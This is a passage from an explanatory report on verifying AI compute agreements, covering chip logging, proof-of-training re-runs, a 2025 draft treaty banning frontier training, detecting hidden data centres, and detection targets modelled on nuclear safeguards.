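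The two sides could use a digital coin flip, like the one in the gateway design, so that neither controls the draw. Once the operator learns which chips the verifier has drawn, it could still cheat by claiming that the ones from the forbidden run had broken. A sample of 300 would include about three of those chips. At the 0.45% annual failure rate cited earlier, one or two of 300 chips would break in a normal year, so three wouldn't look suspicious. Inspectors therefore have to examine broken chips too, and treat a missing chip as a failed inspection.

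### Logs that the operator can't erase

An operator might run old firmware that keeps no log, then install the approved version just before an inspection. To prevent this, the verifier could require each chip to prove months before the inspection that it had updated. Rollback protection would then keep the operator from reinstalling the old version. The chip could also sign each hash and send it to the verifier immediately, so the verifier would still have the hash if the operator erased the chip's copy. Cutting into the chip would usually leave damage that an inspector can find.

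The firmware also needs the location of the weights in memory. Training programs store them in different places, so an operator could leave a harmless model where the firmware reads and train the real one elsewhere. Shavit suggests that the chip also log the program it is running, so that the verifier can work out later how the program used the memory. Alternatively, a trusted server could approve every program in advance, which is more intrusive.

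Sampling doesn't help if somebody has built the same backdoor into every chip, because a sample of 3,000 chips would look as clean as a sample of 300. This is the scheme's most serious weakness against a state that designs its own chips, and a good reason to record data outside the chip, as Cankaya and colleagues propose.

### Honest re-runs that don't match

Computers round the result of nearly every operation, so the order in which they add numbers affects the total. If a machine kept only three significant digits, adding 1,000 + 4 + 4 from left to right would give 1,000, because each 4 would be rounded away. Adding the two 4s first would give 1,010. AI chips add thousands of numbers in parallel, in an order that varies between chip models. *Hawkeye* (2026) notes that the order can vary even on the same hardware. An honest operator's re-run can therefore end with slightly different weights.

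Shavit took the re-run check from *Proof-of-Learning* (2021), a method for proving that someone did the work of training a model. The method accepts a segment of training if re-running it produces weights close enough to the claimed ones. The tolerance has to be loose enough for honest operators to pass but tight enough to reject forgeries.

Later work has tried to remove the differences altogether. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024) got identical results on different types of Nvidia chip by recording which way the original numbers were rounded, but only for models of up to 117 million parameters. In *OPEN-1B*, Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.6-billion-parameter model with every operation in a fixed order, so anyone can re-run a single step on an ordinary computer and get exactly the same bits. The fixed order slows training somewhat,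 and the model is about 300 times smaller than the 500-billion-parameter model in an earlier example. Even so, numerical noise looks like a much smaller obstacle than it did in 2023. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* also predicts that it can be controlled without significant research.

### What a false transcript costs

*Proof-of-Learning* assumed that nobody would forge a transcript if that took more computation than honest training. A state hiding a forbidden run might be willing to do twice the computation. Forgery also turned out to take less computation than the method's designers had hoped. *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2022) presented forgeries that needed a fraction of the computation of earlier ones, and concluded that nobody can make the method provably secure without a better understanding of how neural networks learn.

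*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) presents defences that work in practice but lack a proof. One is to compute the model's starting weights and the order of its training data from a hash of the data. Changing even one bit of the data changes both unpredictably, so the operator can't choose convenient starting weights or arrange the data to steer the model towards a particular result.

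As another defence, the verifier can test each checkpoint on a small sample of the data that supposedly produced it, because a model briefly does better on examples it has just trained on than on similar ones it hasn't seen.

| False transcript | How the verifier can expose it |
|---|---|
| Starts from weights already close to the finished model | Recompute the starting weights from the hash of the data |
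| Joins the start of one run to the end of another | Look for a sudden jump in the weights and for earlier data that the model doesn't remember |
| Fills a gap with invented checkpoints | Test whether each checkpoint remembers its data |
| Leaves out some of the data used | Re-run segments, starting with those where the weights moved unusually far |
| Includes data that the model never saw | Test memory first, then re-run suspicious segments |

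The tests worked on a language model with 124 million parameters. The memory effect was stronger in larger models, although it seemed to weaken near the end of training. When using 1% of the data, the new tests took about 1.3% as much computation as the original run, not counting re-runs. For the $140 million run in the earlier example, that would cost about $1.8 million.

The sampling formula also gives the number of segments to re-run. If 5% of a transcript's segments are false, re-running 59 at random gives a 95% chance of hitting at least one. In a transcript of 1,000 segments, that takes about 6% of the original computation. Dividing the run into 10,000 segments would cut this to 0.6%, but the trainer would have to store ten times as many checkpoints, each of which can take up terabytes. *SciCheck* (2026), a framework for checking scientific models, picks the segments with a random number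 generated only after the trainer has committed to its checkpoints. The trainer can then delete the checkpoints that weren't drawn.

These defences can miss a modest amount of extra data in a few segments. That is acceptable when enforcing a limit on total computation, because a little extra data adds little computation, but not when enforcing a ban on training with certain data.

Reinforcement learning is a bigger gap. The model generates much of its training data as it goes, so nobody can fix the order of the data in advance, and Choi and colleagues say their protocol doesn't apply to it. An operator could describe a large part of a modern training run as reinforcement learning, and the verifier would have much weaker tests for that part.

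*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) takes a fingerprint of the weights at every update instead of at random moments. In a test with a two-billion-parameter model, this made training at most 19% slower and used at most 11% more memory. But the fast version relies on a concealed program on the trainer's own computer, and assumes the trainer can't imitate or alter that program. This assumption may be reasonable when the trainer is a researcher submitting a paper, but not when it is a state.

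### A small log and a protected key

The chip needs a protected key to sign its log, a small amount of memory that the operator can't rewrite, and signed firmware that can freeze the chip and read its memory. At 32 bytes per hash and one hash every ten days, five years of logs would take less than 6 kilobytes.

Sampling requires much less of a chip than metering or locking does. A meter has to count every operation, and a lock has to work every time, often with no inspector nearby. A logging chip can miss nearly everything its operator does and still record a hash that incriminates the operator. It doesn't have to be tamper-proof either, because to hide a run, the operator would need to alter thousands of chips without leaving traces on any that inspectors might pick.

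The pauses may cost more than the hardware. In a cluster of 29,000 chips, one chip or another would take a snapshot about every 30 seconds, and the rest might have to wait while it did. If each pause lasted one second, the cluster would lose about 3% of its computing time. Taking a tenth as many snapshots would reduce the loss to 0.3%, but a chip would have only a 26% chance of holding one after 30 days. The verifier would therefore need nearly four times as many inspections.

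Ansari nonetheless puts proof-of-training in the same "requires R&D" category as on-chip metering, mainly because nobody has a provably secure and efficient way to check transcripts. The trusted cluster may be the harder part politically. Scher and Thiergart call shared computing infrastructure of this kind "a tall order".

The re-run check has outlasted the rest of Shavit's design. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, would monitor chips partly by re-running declared work. Shavit suggests that companies start preparing before any treaty exists, by publishing hashes of their training transcripts and letting governments practise inspecting chips in their data centres.

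## Enforcing a ban on frontier training: the 2025 draft treaty

Random inspections work only if the verifier has a list of chips to draw from. For a worldwide ban on frontier training, that list has to be nearly complete and include chips that companies bought years before the ban.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* is a full draft treaty banning frontier training. Aaron Scher and three colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit, published it in November 2025. Its premise, according to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), is that catastrophe is the most likely outcome if anyone builds a superhuman AI with present methods. Under the agreement, the United States and China would lead a coalition that halts such work, possibly for decades. The July 2026 version still says that the political will does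 not exist.

### What the treaty would ban

The treaty sets three limits on the computation used in training:

- Nobody may carry out a training run above 10²⁴ FLOP.
- Nobody may spend more than 10²³ FLOP on further training of a model that existed before the treaty.
- Any run above 10²² FLOP needs written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and may use only techniques on an approved list.

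The coalition could make exceptions for uses such as medical technology and self-driving cars.

These limits are very low. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP is a hundredth the size of the 10²⁶ FLOP run in earlier examples, and would cost about $1.4 million at the same prices. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 was trained with about three times that much computation, and by mid-2025 between 50 and 100 models had been trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP. People could keep using those models, because the weights of many are already on the internet. The limit of 10²³ FLOP is meant to stop anyone from improving them much.

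*How to Catch a GPU*, by Raymond Koopmanschap and Otto Barten of the Existential Risk Observatory, compares eight proposals for international agreements. Four of them limit training, and the draft treaty has the lowest limit. The limit in Aguirre's proposal, 10²⁷ FLOP, is a thousand times higher. The drafters chose a low limit because nobody knows how much computation makes a model dangerous, and because they expect better algorithms to make models of any given size more capable.

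### Gathering the chips

The treaty would require monitoring of every cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few individuals own that many. In 8-bit arithmetic at 50% utilisation, they would perform 10²² FLOP in about a week and 10²⁴ FLOP in two years. Chips count as one cluster if they are in the same place, if the links between their machines carry more than 25 gigabits a second in total, or if they work together on a job. Breaking up a cluster to get below the threshold is itself a violation.

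Each government would have 120 days to find the clusters on its territory, register them, and house them in facilities open to inspection. A large data centre could stay where it is, under its current owner, once it had the necessary monitoring equipment. Clusters of fewer than 1,000 H100-equivalents would move to a larger site, and their owners would use them over a network, as cloud customers already do. Moving chips again would require two weeks' notice and the coalition's approval. A broken chip would count as a working one until the coalition certified its destruction.

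A table in an appendix sets out a timetable by cluster size and gives the drafters' ratings of two ways for other countries to check it.

| Cluster size, in H100-equivalents | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | Registered by | Satellite and aerial images | Tracking through firmware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Under 3 hours | Day 1 | Very useful | No use listed |
| 10,000 | 1.2 days | Day 1 | Very useful | No use listed |
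| 1,000 | 12 days | Day 10 | Somewhat useful | No use listed |
| 100 | 117 days | Day 100 | No use listed | Somewhat useful |
| 16 | 2 years | Year 2 | No use listed | Somewhat useful |

The largest clusters come first because they are the easiest to find and could break the rule fastest. But a mid-sized cluster of 900 H100-equivalents could stay unmonitored until day 100, and by then it could have finished seven forbidden runs. The treaty's text also gives governments 120 days for every cluster, but the appendix allows two years for those between 16 and 100 H100-equivalents. The longer period seems more realistic, since the drafters say that clusters below 100 may be quite difficult to find.

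The 16-chip limit also depends on banning much of the research that makes training more efficient. If the computation needed for a given level of ability keeps falling by about two-thirds a year, the rate cited earlier, the limit would have to drop to about five chips after one year and about two chips after two years to give the same protection. Governments would eventually have to monitor home computers, which the drafters consider morally undesirable and perhaps impossible.

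### Inspectors, cameras and the off switch

The ban is the strictest rule compared here, but at first it would rely least on features in the chips themselves. Millions of the chips it covers are already in use without the necessary features, and their owners could refuse a firmware update. The drafters therefore see gathering the chips as the only feasible option at present, short of destroying them. Drawing on CNAS's estimates, they expect that developing features that could withstand a state trying to cheat in secret would take two to five years. Retrofitting existing chips would take another one or two years, provided that governments already knew where the chips were. Chip features might therefore take over some of the enforcement three to seven years after serious development began.

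Until then, the treaty would rely on resident inspectors, tamper-proof cameras, and the kinds of outside measurements and re-runs already described for declared data centres. Operators could also replace fast network cables with slow ones, so that the chips could run finished models but couldn't train large ones with 2025 methods. This is a cruder version of the "fixed set", and better low-bandwidth training would defeat it too. The treaty would ban research into training methods that work outside monitored facilities.

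If the coalition's technical body decides that it can't be sure what a group of chips is doing, the operator has to switch them off, and inspectors have to keep checking that they stay off. This works on chips from any manufacturer, because inspectors can see that the machines are off and that the site draws hardly any electricity. Export agencies and domestic regulators can't order shutdowns as freely, because they want most chips to keep working. Shutdowns are also expensive. At $2 per chip-hour, idling 100,000 H100s would lose $4.8 million a day in rent. This cost gives everyone a reason to develop on-chip features, which could later let more chips run with fewer inspectors.

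A government could still expel the inspectors and turn the power back on, and its largest sites would pass the limit within hours. The drafters think that if the coalition destroyed the chips and dismantled the industry that makes them, a country might need a decade or more to rebuild, which would give others far longer to react. But the world would lose everything those chips are now used for. The drafters chose to keep the chips, partly because other countries can more easily disable chips in known places.

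### The chip that never joined

Koopmanschap and Barten divide enforcement into three problems: keeping monitored chips within the rules, bringing newly made chips under monitoring, and finding hidden ones. They expect governments could solve the first two today, because each has a crude fallback. Governments can cut power to a monitored site and halt production at any factory they can't monitor. Only a few factories matter, because TSMC and ASML have few rivals and only three firms make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need. China's growing chip industry makes this harder, though the treaty would put Chinese factories under monitoring too.

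Hidden chips have no such fallback. Suppose a government keeps 20,000 H100s in an undeclared building. The verifier has no public keys for them and doesn't know to send them a challenge. The government won't install firmware that logs snapshots or requires a licence, and a random draw can't pick serial numbers that aren't on the list. The drafters suggest bundling location tracking with essential security updates, but expect that to work mainly on individuals, not secret state projects.

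An operating licence built into each chip at the factory would help, because a hidden chip would stop working once its licence ran out. But the chips that a government could hide on the day the treaty starts don't have such a licence.

If the coalition did capture every new chip, the hidden stock couldn't grow, and governments would need to search for it only when the treaty began. The hidden chips would also age, but they would threaten the treaty for longer than the three to four years that Petrie and Aarne gave for frontier training, because the treaty's limit is so far below the frontier.

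### From owners to addresses

Sales records are a good place to start looking for a hidden cluster. Using Epoch AI's data, Koopmanschap and Barten report that 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips can be traced to the company that owns them. Of the other 4.5 million, they attribute 1.1 million to China and 3.4 million to smaller companies and unknown buyers. They think much of this could be traced as well, which would leave around a million chips unaccounted for. That is a rough ceiling on the size of a hidden cluster, if one exists.

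"Traced" overstates what the data can show. Epoch AI says in *AI Chip Owners* that it has no definitive breakdown of ownership. For Nvidia's largest customers, it divides up Nvidia's revenue using analysts' estimates, then adjusts the result for each customer's capital spending. This gives a fair idea of how much computing power Microsoft owns, but it wouldn't reveal that 10,000 chips had gone missing. The totals are probably in H100-equivalents, the unit Epoch AI uses to add up chips, and they are already out of date. Epoch AI puts shipments of the chips Broadcom helps make for Google at 2 million H100-equivalents in the third quarter of 2026 alone. Inspectors with access to the sellers' records should be able to account for chips much more accurately.

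Even a correct list of owners doesn't show where the chips are. Epoch had located facilities holding 15% of the 20.2 million, although it was looking only for large ones. In 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*, Epoch says that many data centres below 100 megawatts could add up to a significant amount of AI computing.

Outside researchers can learn a lot about a large data centre that nobody is hiding. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* estimates the capacity of one Google site in Nebraska at 199,000 H100-equivalents, based partly on satellite images, cooling equipment and regulatory filings.

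A data centre is recognisable in a satellite image mainly by its cooling equipment. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling towers or large chillers, which look out of place on a building of only 2,000 square metres. At a site with 1,000, the coolers resemble those on a hospital or supermarket. A cluster of 100 fits in a 12-metre container, and its outdoor units look like ordinary air conditioning.

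Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites reliably find sites above about 10 megawatts and may miss smaller ones. Their evidence is a single open study, published by Joshua Clymer in 2025, that tested an image classifier. The classifier recognised every site above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below, the largest of which was 3.2 megawatts. Four misses are too few to show that satellites can't find small sites, because a method that finds half of them would still miss four in a row about 6% of the time. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that they rely on one study and that intelligence agencies may be able to do better. The agencies would have to do much better, though, because a 10-megawatt site holds roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents, more than 600 times the treaty's limit for an unmonitored cluster.

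Electricity records have the same problem. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide above 10 megawatts. Inspectors could plausibly visit them all, given that the International Atomic Energy Agency monitors more than 700 nuclear facilities. But the same source puts the number above 0.1 megawatts, or about 100 H100-equivalents, at 10,000 to 30,000, and millions of ordinary commercial customers have similar loads. A data centre could also be hidden in a facility registered as another kind of heavy electricity user, so the treaty's drafters suggest sending inspectors to every aluminium smelter to check that it hasn't been secretly converted.

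### Sites built to stay hidden

Those detection limits assume that nobody is trying to hide a site. Koopmanschap and Barten call the effect of deliberate concealment highly uncertain. They can't rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although one at the top of that range would be difficult to hide. They don't examine how the United States and China would check each other's searches, or what should happen after someone finds a violation.

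A hidden site might not need the public grid. Scher and Thiergart estimate that 100,000 H100s draw about 130 megawatts, and they note that the reactors on some aircraft carriers produce up to the low hundreds of megawatts. They conclude that a state may be able to generate substantial power in secret.

*Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) examines whether a state could hide 100,000 H100-equivalents on the seabed. The site would need 75 to 100 sealed pods, each drawing 2 megawatts, which is more than any independently verified underwater pod has used. Supplying electricity and cooling looks feasible, but repairs would be a severe problem. When Meta trained a version of its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, it had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days. At the same rate per chip, 100,000 chips would have one about every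 half hour. Common repairs, such as unplugging and reseating a network connector, need a person on site, so the operator would have to install a lot of spare equipment.

Once the pods were running, other countries would struggle to find them. In most coastal waters, currents would spread the heat until the change at the surface was smaller than the natural variation. To hear the pods, a floating listening device would have to be within roughly 5 to 20 km, which probably means inside the state's territorial waters, and the hum of their transformers sounds much like that of a wind farm or a pumping station. Construction is easier to spot because only about 60 ships lay submarine cables, and perhaps 20 to 30 of them can handle the power cables such a site needs. Repairs would also bring ships back to the same place. But a cable the state laid before the treaty took effect might never attract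 attention.

Teague and colleagues conclude that a state would more likely use a mine or an ordinary-looking industrial building, where deliveries and technicians attract little notice. They didn't analyse land sites in the same detail, but their reasoning is convincing because a hidden cluster on land avoids the worst of the repair problem.

People are probably the best source of information about hidden sites. The treaty's drafters rate whistleblower programmes as very useful to other countries at every cluster size from 16 to 100,000. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* also suggests asking companies that sell other specialised data-centre equipment for information, and checking the design of declared sites for hidden rooms, as nuclear inspectors do. It warns that inspectors would struggle to find hidden sites with strong operational security.

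The draft treaty provides for challenge inspections, in which one country asks to visit a suspected site in another. The treaty's Executive Council, which would initially consist of the United States and China, would have the power to approve these inspections. Because the council's proactive decisions require consensus, either government could seemingly block an inspection on its own territory. Negotiators would have to remove that veto, because these two countries are also the ones most able to hide a large cluster.

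## How much undetected compute each objective can tolerate

Inspectors will never account for every chip, so rule-writers must decide how much cheating can go undetected before a rule fails. An assurance target defines this limit as the largest violation that may go undetected, for how long, and with what probability. For example, a treaty might aim for a 90% chance of discovering any secret training run before it reaches 10²⁶ FLOP.

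Harack and colleagues consider a foolproof system that covers 80% of a country's chips. They say that how much the other 20% matters depends on the political reasons for the agreement, and add that no agreement in history has been perfectly verifiable. It also depends on how many chips the 20% represents. At a site with 100,000 H100s, the uncovered 20% would take about 145 days to perform 10²⁶ FLOP. With the 2.8 million H100-equivalents that ChinaTalk estimated for China, the uncovered 20% would take about five days.

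### How nuclear inspectors set their target

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has used such targets for decades. Its "significant quantity" is the approximate amount of nuclear material from which somebody might be able to make a bomb, allowing for losses during manufacture. That amount is 8 kg of plutonium, or enough highly enriched uranium to contain 25 kg of uranium-235.

The time available for detection depends on how long a state would need to turn the material into bomb components. The agency estimates 7 to 10 days for plutonium metal, 1 to 3 months for plutonium in used reactor fuel, and 3 to 12 months for low-enriched uranium. Inspectors therefore have to check plutonium metal far more often than used fuel.

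In its plan for a particular state, the IAEA may set a required probability of detecting the diversion of one significant quantity within a given period, and this probability can vary from one state to another. A single check can have a much lower detection probability than the whole plan. One example in the agency's glossary is an inspection of fresh fuel with a 50% chance of finding gross defects.

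According to *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, an advisory group proposed these numbers in 1977 as provisional guidelines for planning inspections, not as requirements. None of them was derived directly from physics. The group also included a fourth number, the probability of a false alarm. AI negotiators could start with similarly rough figures if they expected to revise them more often.

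### Chip-days instead of kilograms

A chip can work on a forbidden run overnight and be back at its declared job in the morning with nothing missing from the inventory, whereas removing plutonium from a store leaves less plutonium there. A chip is more like a declared reactor that a state secretly uses to make plutonium, because both produce more the longer they run.

A target for compute therefore has to combine the number of chips with the time they run. At 10¹⁵ FLOP a second and 40% utilisation, one H100 performs about 3.5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP a day. If *N* hidden chips run for *D* days before somebody finds and stops them, they stay below a limit of *L* FLOP only if

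*N* × *D* < *L* ÷ (3.5 × 10¹⁹).

For a limit of 10²⁶ FLOP, the right-hand side is about 2.9 million chip-days.

| Hidden H100-equivalents | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to 10²⁵ FLOP | Time to 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 5 years | 50 years | 500 years |
| 750 | 39 days | 13 months | 10.6 years |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 29 days | 290 days |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 3 days | 29 days |

The draft treaty's appendix gives times 2.5 times shorter for the same clusters, because it assumes 8-bit arithmetic and 50% utilisation.

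A verifier that needs 90 days to find a hidden cluster and get it switched off can tolerate missing about 32,000 chips under a limit of 10²⁶ FLOP, but only about 320 under the draft treaty's limit of 10²⁴. Halving the delay doubles the number of chips the verifier can miss.

The chips don't have to be in one place. Scher and Thiergart consider a run on 100,000 H100s spread over 20 data centres, and argue that a state would willingly pay 30% more to hide it this way. If the extra cost were all computing time, the run in the table's last row would take 38 days instead of 29. The target therefore has to cover all the hidden chips in a country, because a state could stay under a per-site limit by splitting the chips among 20 sites.

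Some proposals also limit how fast anyone may compute. *How to Catch a GPU* reports that Miotti and colleagues would ban speeds above 10¹⁹ FLOP a second, the peak speed of about 10,000 H100s, as well as training runs above 10²⁷ FLOP. At 40% utilisation, an operator that obeyed the speed limit would need nearly eight years to exceed the training limit. Aguirre's speed limit is ten times higher, which shortens the time to about 290 days.

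### Export controls: leakage compared with the rival's own supply

Smuggled chips add to China's existing computing power, so the harm depends on how large the addition is. Suppose China's stock of 2.8 million H100-equivalents doubles every year. Another 28,000 smuggled chips, or 1%, would put it about five days ahead of schedule, and another 10% would put it about seven weeks ahead. If smuggled chips made up a third of the total, as the high estimate cited earlier suggests, the stock would be 50% larger than without them, putting China about seven months ahead.

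A single developer with those 28,000 chips could perform 10²⁶ FLOP in about 100 days. But a country with 2.8 million chips could already give one developer 28,000, so the smuggled chips don't let the country do anything new.

This reasoning doesn't extend to countries with few chips of their own. If a country has 1,000 H100-equivalents, one smuggled shipment of 10,000 multiplies its computing power by eleven. The exporting government should therefore express its tolerance as a share of each country's existing supply, and watch the countries with the smallest supplies more closely than their purchases alone would justify.

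Early detection matters here mainly because it can stop the next sale to the same buyer. BIS could reasonably aim to notice within a few months that a customer has lost several thousand chips, and accept that it will often miss the loss of a few hundred.

### Domestic rules: one unreported run

A domestic regulator can accept almost no unreported runs above the legal threshold, because each one may have produced a model the law was meant to cover. But it can accept gaps in a developer's records that are too small to hide a whole run.

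The company with 200,000 H100s can perform nearly 7 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 100 days. If its records leave 14% of that work unexplained, the gap is large enough for a run of 10²⁶ FLOP. Over a year, a gap of only 4% is enough. The regulator therefore has to settle discrepancies every few months or require much more accurate records.

The regulator has more room for error on timing. If it discovers an unreported run six months late, it can still fine the company, demand the missing documents and test the model. But if a model becomes dangerous before its release, the regulator would have to find the 29,000-chip run from the earlier examples within 100 days.

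### Treaties: one decisive breach

A treaty partner has to detect a violation and respond before the violation could give the other side a decisive advantage.

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause in which a leading country and a follower both stop improving their AI. If the follower secretly resumes, the leader has to notice and restart its own programme before the follower catches up. Catching up takes 12 months if the follower resumes at the start of the pause. Because both sides keep adding chips, it takes only 8.6 months if the follower resumes after one year, and 5.7 months after two. A verifier that needs ten months to notice would therefore be in time at the start of the pause but too late a year into it. The nuclear conversion times don't shrink like this, because the time needed to shape eight kilograms of plutonium metal doesn't change from year to year.

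The model also gives the probability of detection needed to deter cheating. In its example, each country values compliance at 2.5, a successful secret advance at 3.2 and an open race at 1.0. A country caught cheating ends up in the race. If *p* is the probability that it is caught in time, cheating has an expected value of 3.2 − 2.2*p*, so compliance is the better choice when *p* is above about 32%.

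That seems surprisingly low, and it is only enough to deter cheating. A government that cheated anyway would succeed 68% of the time. Reducing that chance to 5% would take about eight times as much monitoring, enough to find a violation after four months on average instead of 31.

In Gan's example, neither country would pay for that much monitoring. The most they would accept gives about a 49% chance of detection at the start of the pause. Deterrence gets more expensive as the time available shrinks, and after about 19 months it costs more than cooperation is worth to either side. Halving the cost of monitoring would extend this period to about 32 months.

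The payoffs are invented for illustration, so the 32% figure shouldn't be used as a target. The model also assumes that the follower can run its entire normal programme in secret. A follower limited to a few hidden clusters would need longer to catch up. On the other hand, the model leaves out false alarms. In a real treaty, one mistaken finding could restart the race, which is a good reason to adopt the fourth number nuclear inspectors use, the false alarm probability.

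Deterring a breach may be enough if it would give the cheater a temporary advantage and the cheater's leaders weigh the risks roughly as they do in the model. If one breach could cause a catastrophe, the verifier has to prevent it, which requires the much higher probability of detection, even if governments are reluctant to pay for it.

To turn this into a number of chips, the parties would have to agree on how much compute a decisive breach takes, which nobody knows. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says that the largest training runs have probably passed 10²⁶ FLOP. If the parties settled on 10²⁷ FLOP and needed a year to find a violation and respond, they could tolerate at most about 79,000 undetected H100-equivalents, and they would want a large safety margin below that.

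### Better algorithms shrink the allowance

That margin wouldn't last, because developers keep finding ways to reach the same ability with less compute. Researchers can measure this by finding later models that matched earlier ones with less training compute, as *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) does to check its estimates.

Estimates of how fast efficiency improves vary widely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a 2024 study that found it improving by a factor of 2 to 6 a year, and Scher and Thiergart use about 3. *The Closing Window* reports estimates from 3 to 60. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) gives only about 2.1.

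A training run of 10²⁶ FLOP today takes 29,000 H100s for 100 days. The table below shows how many H100s would produce an equally capable model in the same time at these rates.

| Yearly improvement in efficiency | H100s needed after one year | H100s needed after three years |
|---|---|---|
| 2.1 times | 13,800 | 3,100 |
| 3 times | 9,600 | 1,100 |
| 6 times | 4,800 | 130 |
| 60 times | 480 | Less than 1 |

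The rate in the last row is hard to believe over the long term, since a single chip would be enough within three years. Planners can reasonably assume a factor of three, but a treaty should still work if the factor is six.

Small hidden clusters may benefit less from algorithmic progress than the table suggests. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* attributes 88% of the gains it measures, on a logarithmic scale, to changes whose benefit depends on the size of the run. If that is right, much of the improvement goes to developers that also use more compute, and a secret run on 750 chips would benefit less.

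A cheater can also gain by waiting. At today's efficiency, 10,000 hidden H100s would need almost eight years for a run of 10²⁷ FLOP. If efficiency triples every year, an operator that waits two years needs only a ninth of the computation for the same result and finishes less than three years from now. The draft treaty's ban on efficiency research would slow these gains if it worked, but verifying the ban requires checking what researchers are working on, which can't be done by counting chips.

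Scher and Thiergart also cite an increase of about 1.6 times a year in the computing that chips do per watt. Combined with a threefold annual gain from better algorithms, a training run that draws 10 megawatts today would draw less than half a megawatt in two years, well below the size at which satellites can reliably find a data centre.

Regulators nonetheless face pressure to raise their thresholds. Ansari cites Erben and colleagues, who recommend raising the EU's threshold from 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ FLOP. Compute at the frontier is growing about fivefold a year, so a fixed threshold covers more and more developers, including many well behind the leaders. A regulator interested only in the most advanced models can raise the threshold as the frontier moves, but one worried about a particular dangerous ability has to lower it.

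### Is training compute still the right thing to count?

Scher and Thiergart call the compute used in pre-training, the main training run, a highly imperfect proxy for risk. They expect that agreements may have to cover later training or the use of finished models. Distillation and using more compute per answer already weaken the link between training compute and ability.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* also favors limiting what models can do in principle, but it limits compute because nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it. This is a strong reason to keep a limit on training compute, since tests on a finished model come too late to stop the training, although it doesn't show that such a limit is sufficient.

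The assurance target changes if a dangerous model already exists. The tolerable number of hidden chips then depends on how many copies of the model would be dangerous, and the time allowed for detection is close to zero. Suppose somebody steals a model with 500 billion parameters and runs it on 10,000 hidden H100s. Even at 4% utilisation, a tenth of the figure used for training, the chips could produce 400,000 tokens a second, enough for 8,000 copies each writing 50 tokens a second. A verifier looking for a secret training run has until the run ends, but these copies could start causing harm on the first day.

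Another view is that the margin over rivals matters more than any absolute amount of compute. Scher and Thiergart describe a "performance effect", in which the developers with the most compute stay ahead because they benefit from better algorithms too. A government that mainly wants the best models can therefore concentrate on the largest computing projects and worry less about small hidden ones. In Gan's model, the required monitoring also depends on the rival's position. A follower that is six months behind but has as much compute as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months instead of 12, and deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring.

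The margin is the right measure for export controls, which aim to keep a rival behind. It works badly for dangers that don't depend on who is ahead. A model that can help a small group make a pathogen remains dangerous even when a better model exists elsewhere, unless the better model provides a defence. A ban on frontier training also removes the performance effect, because once the leaders stop, a small hidden project can eventually overtake them.

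## Who should check the evidence

A 90% chance of detecting a violation is worth little if whoever detects it has a reason to keep quiet. Checking AI chips involves four roles that people often treat as one:

- making the chip, including the circuits that measure and sign;
- holding the signing keys, which vouch for each chip's identity and approve its firmware;
- receiving the data;
- deciding whether somebody broke the rule.

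Each role offers a different way to cheat. The maker can build in a circuit that miscounts. A keyholder can certify a fake chip or approve firmware that sends false reports. The recipient can leak data or withhold it, and the judge can overlook a violation or invent one. If one organisation holds all four roles, outsiders are unlikely to notice any of this.

### Nvidia as its own inspector

On 30 November 2026 Nvidia said it would require "neoclouds" (cloud companies that mainly rent out AI chips) outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence tool. The tool lets customers prove the identity and location of their chips, and the records are used in BIS audits (Stanciuc, 2026, *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’*). It already covered more than 100,000 chips, about 0.5% of the 20.2 million frontier AI chips counted earlier. Nvidia had originally presented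 it as an opt-in service for keeping data centres running smoothly.

In Nvidia's technical description of the identity check, a program on the customer's server collects measurements of the chip's firmware and settings. The chip signs these measurements using a certificate based on Nvidia's root of trust. The program sends them to an Nvidia service, which compares them with the values Nvidia expects and returns a pass or a fail. The check runs daily or on demand.

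Nvidia makes the chip, controls the root of trust, receives the measurements and decides whether the chip passes. BIS decides whether anyone broke the law, but it relies on evidence that has gone through both Nvidia and the customer.

The signed check works on Nvidia's Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips but not on the older Hopper generation, which includes the H100 and H200. It shows only that a chip is genuine. According to PC Guide's *Nvidia can now track the location of AI GPUs*, the tool estimated location from the delay between the chip and Nvidia's servers, with accuracy similar to an IP address lookup. This is much weaker than the guaranteed bound on location that a timed, signed reply can give.

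BIS could take over part of the checking fairly cheaply. If Nvidia shared the expected values, BIS could send its own random challenges and check the signatures itself. It would still have to trust Nvidia's chips and keys, but it would no longer depend on Nvidia to report a valuable customer's failed check. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* notes that Nvidia hasn't disclosed any penalty for customers who don't comply. The reporting duty in the March text of the Chip Security Act would at least get such failures reported to BIS.

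### Megaspeed and the unopened boxes

The case of Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company under US criminal investigation, shows the risk of relying on a vendor most clearly. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and when the US government described the case in November 2026, it had announced no charges.

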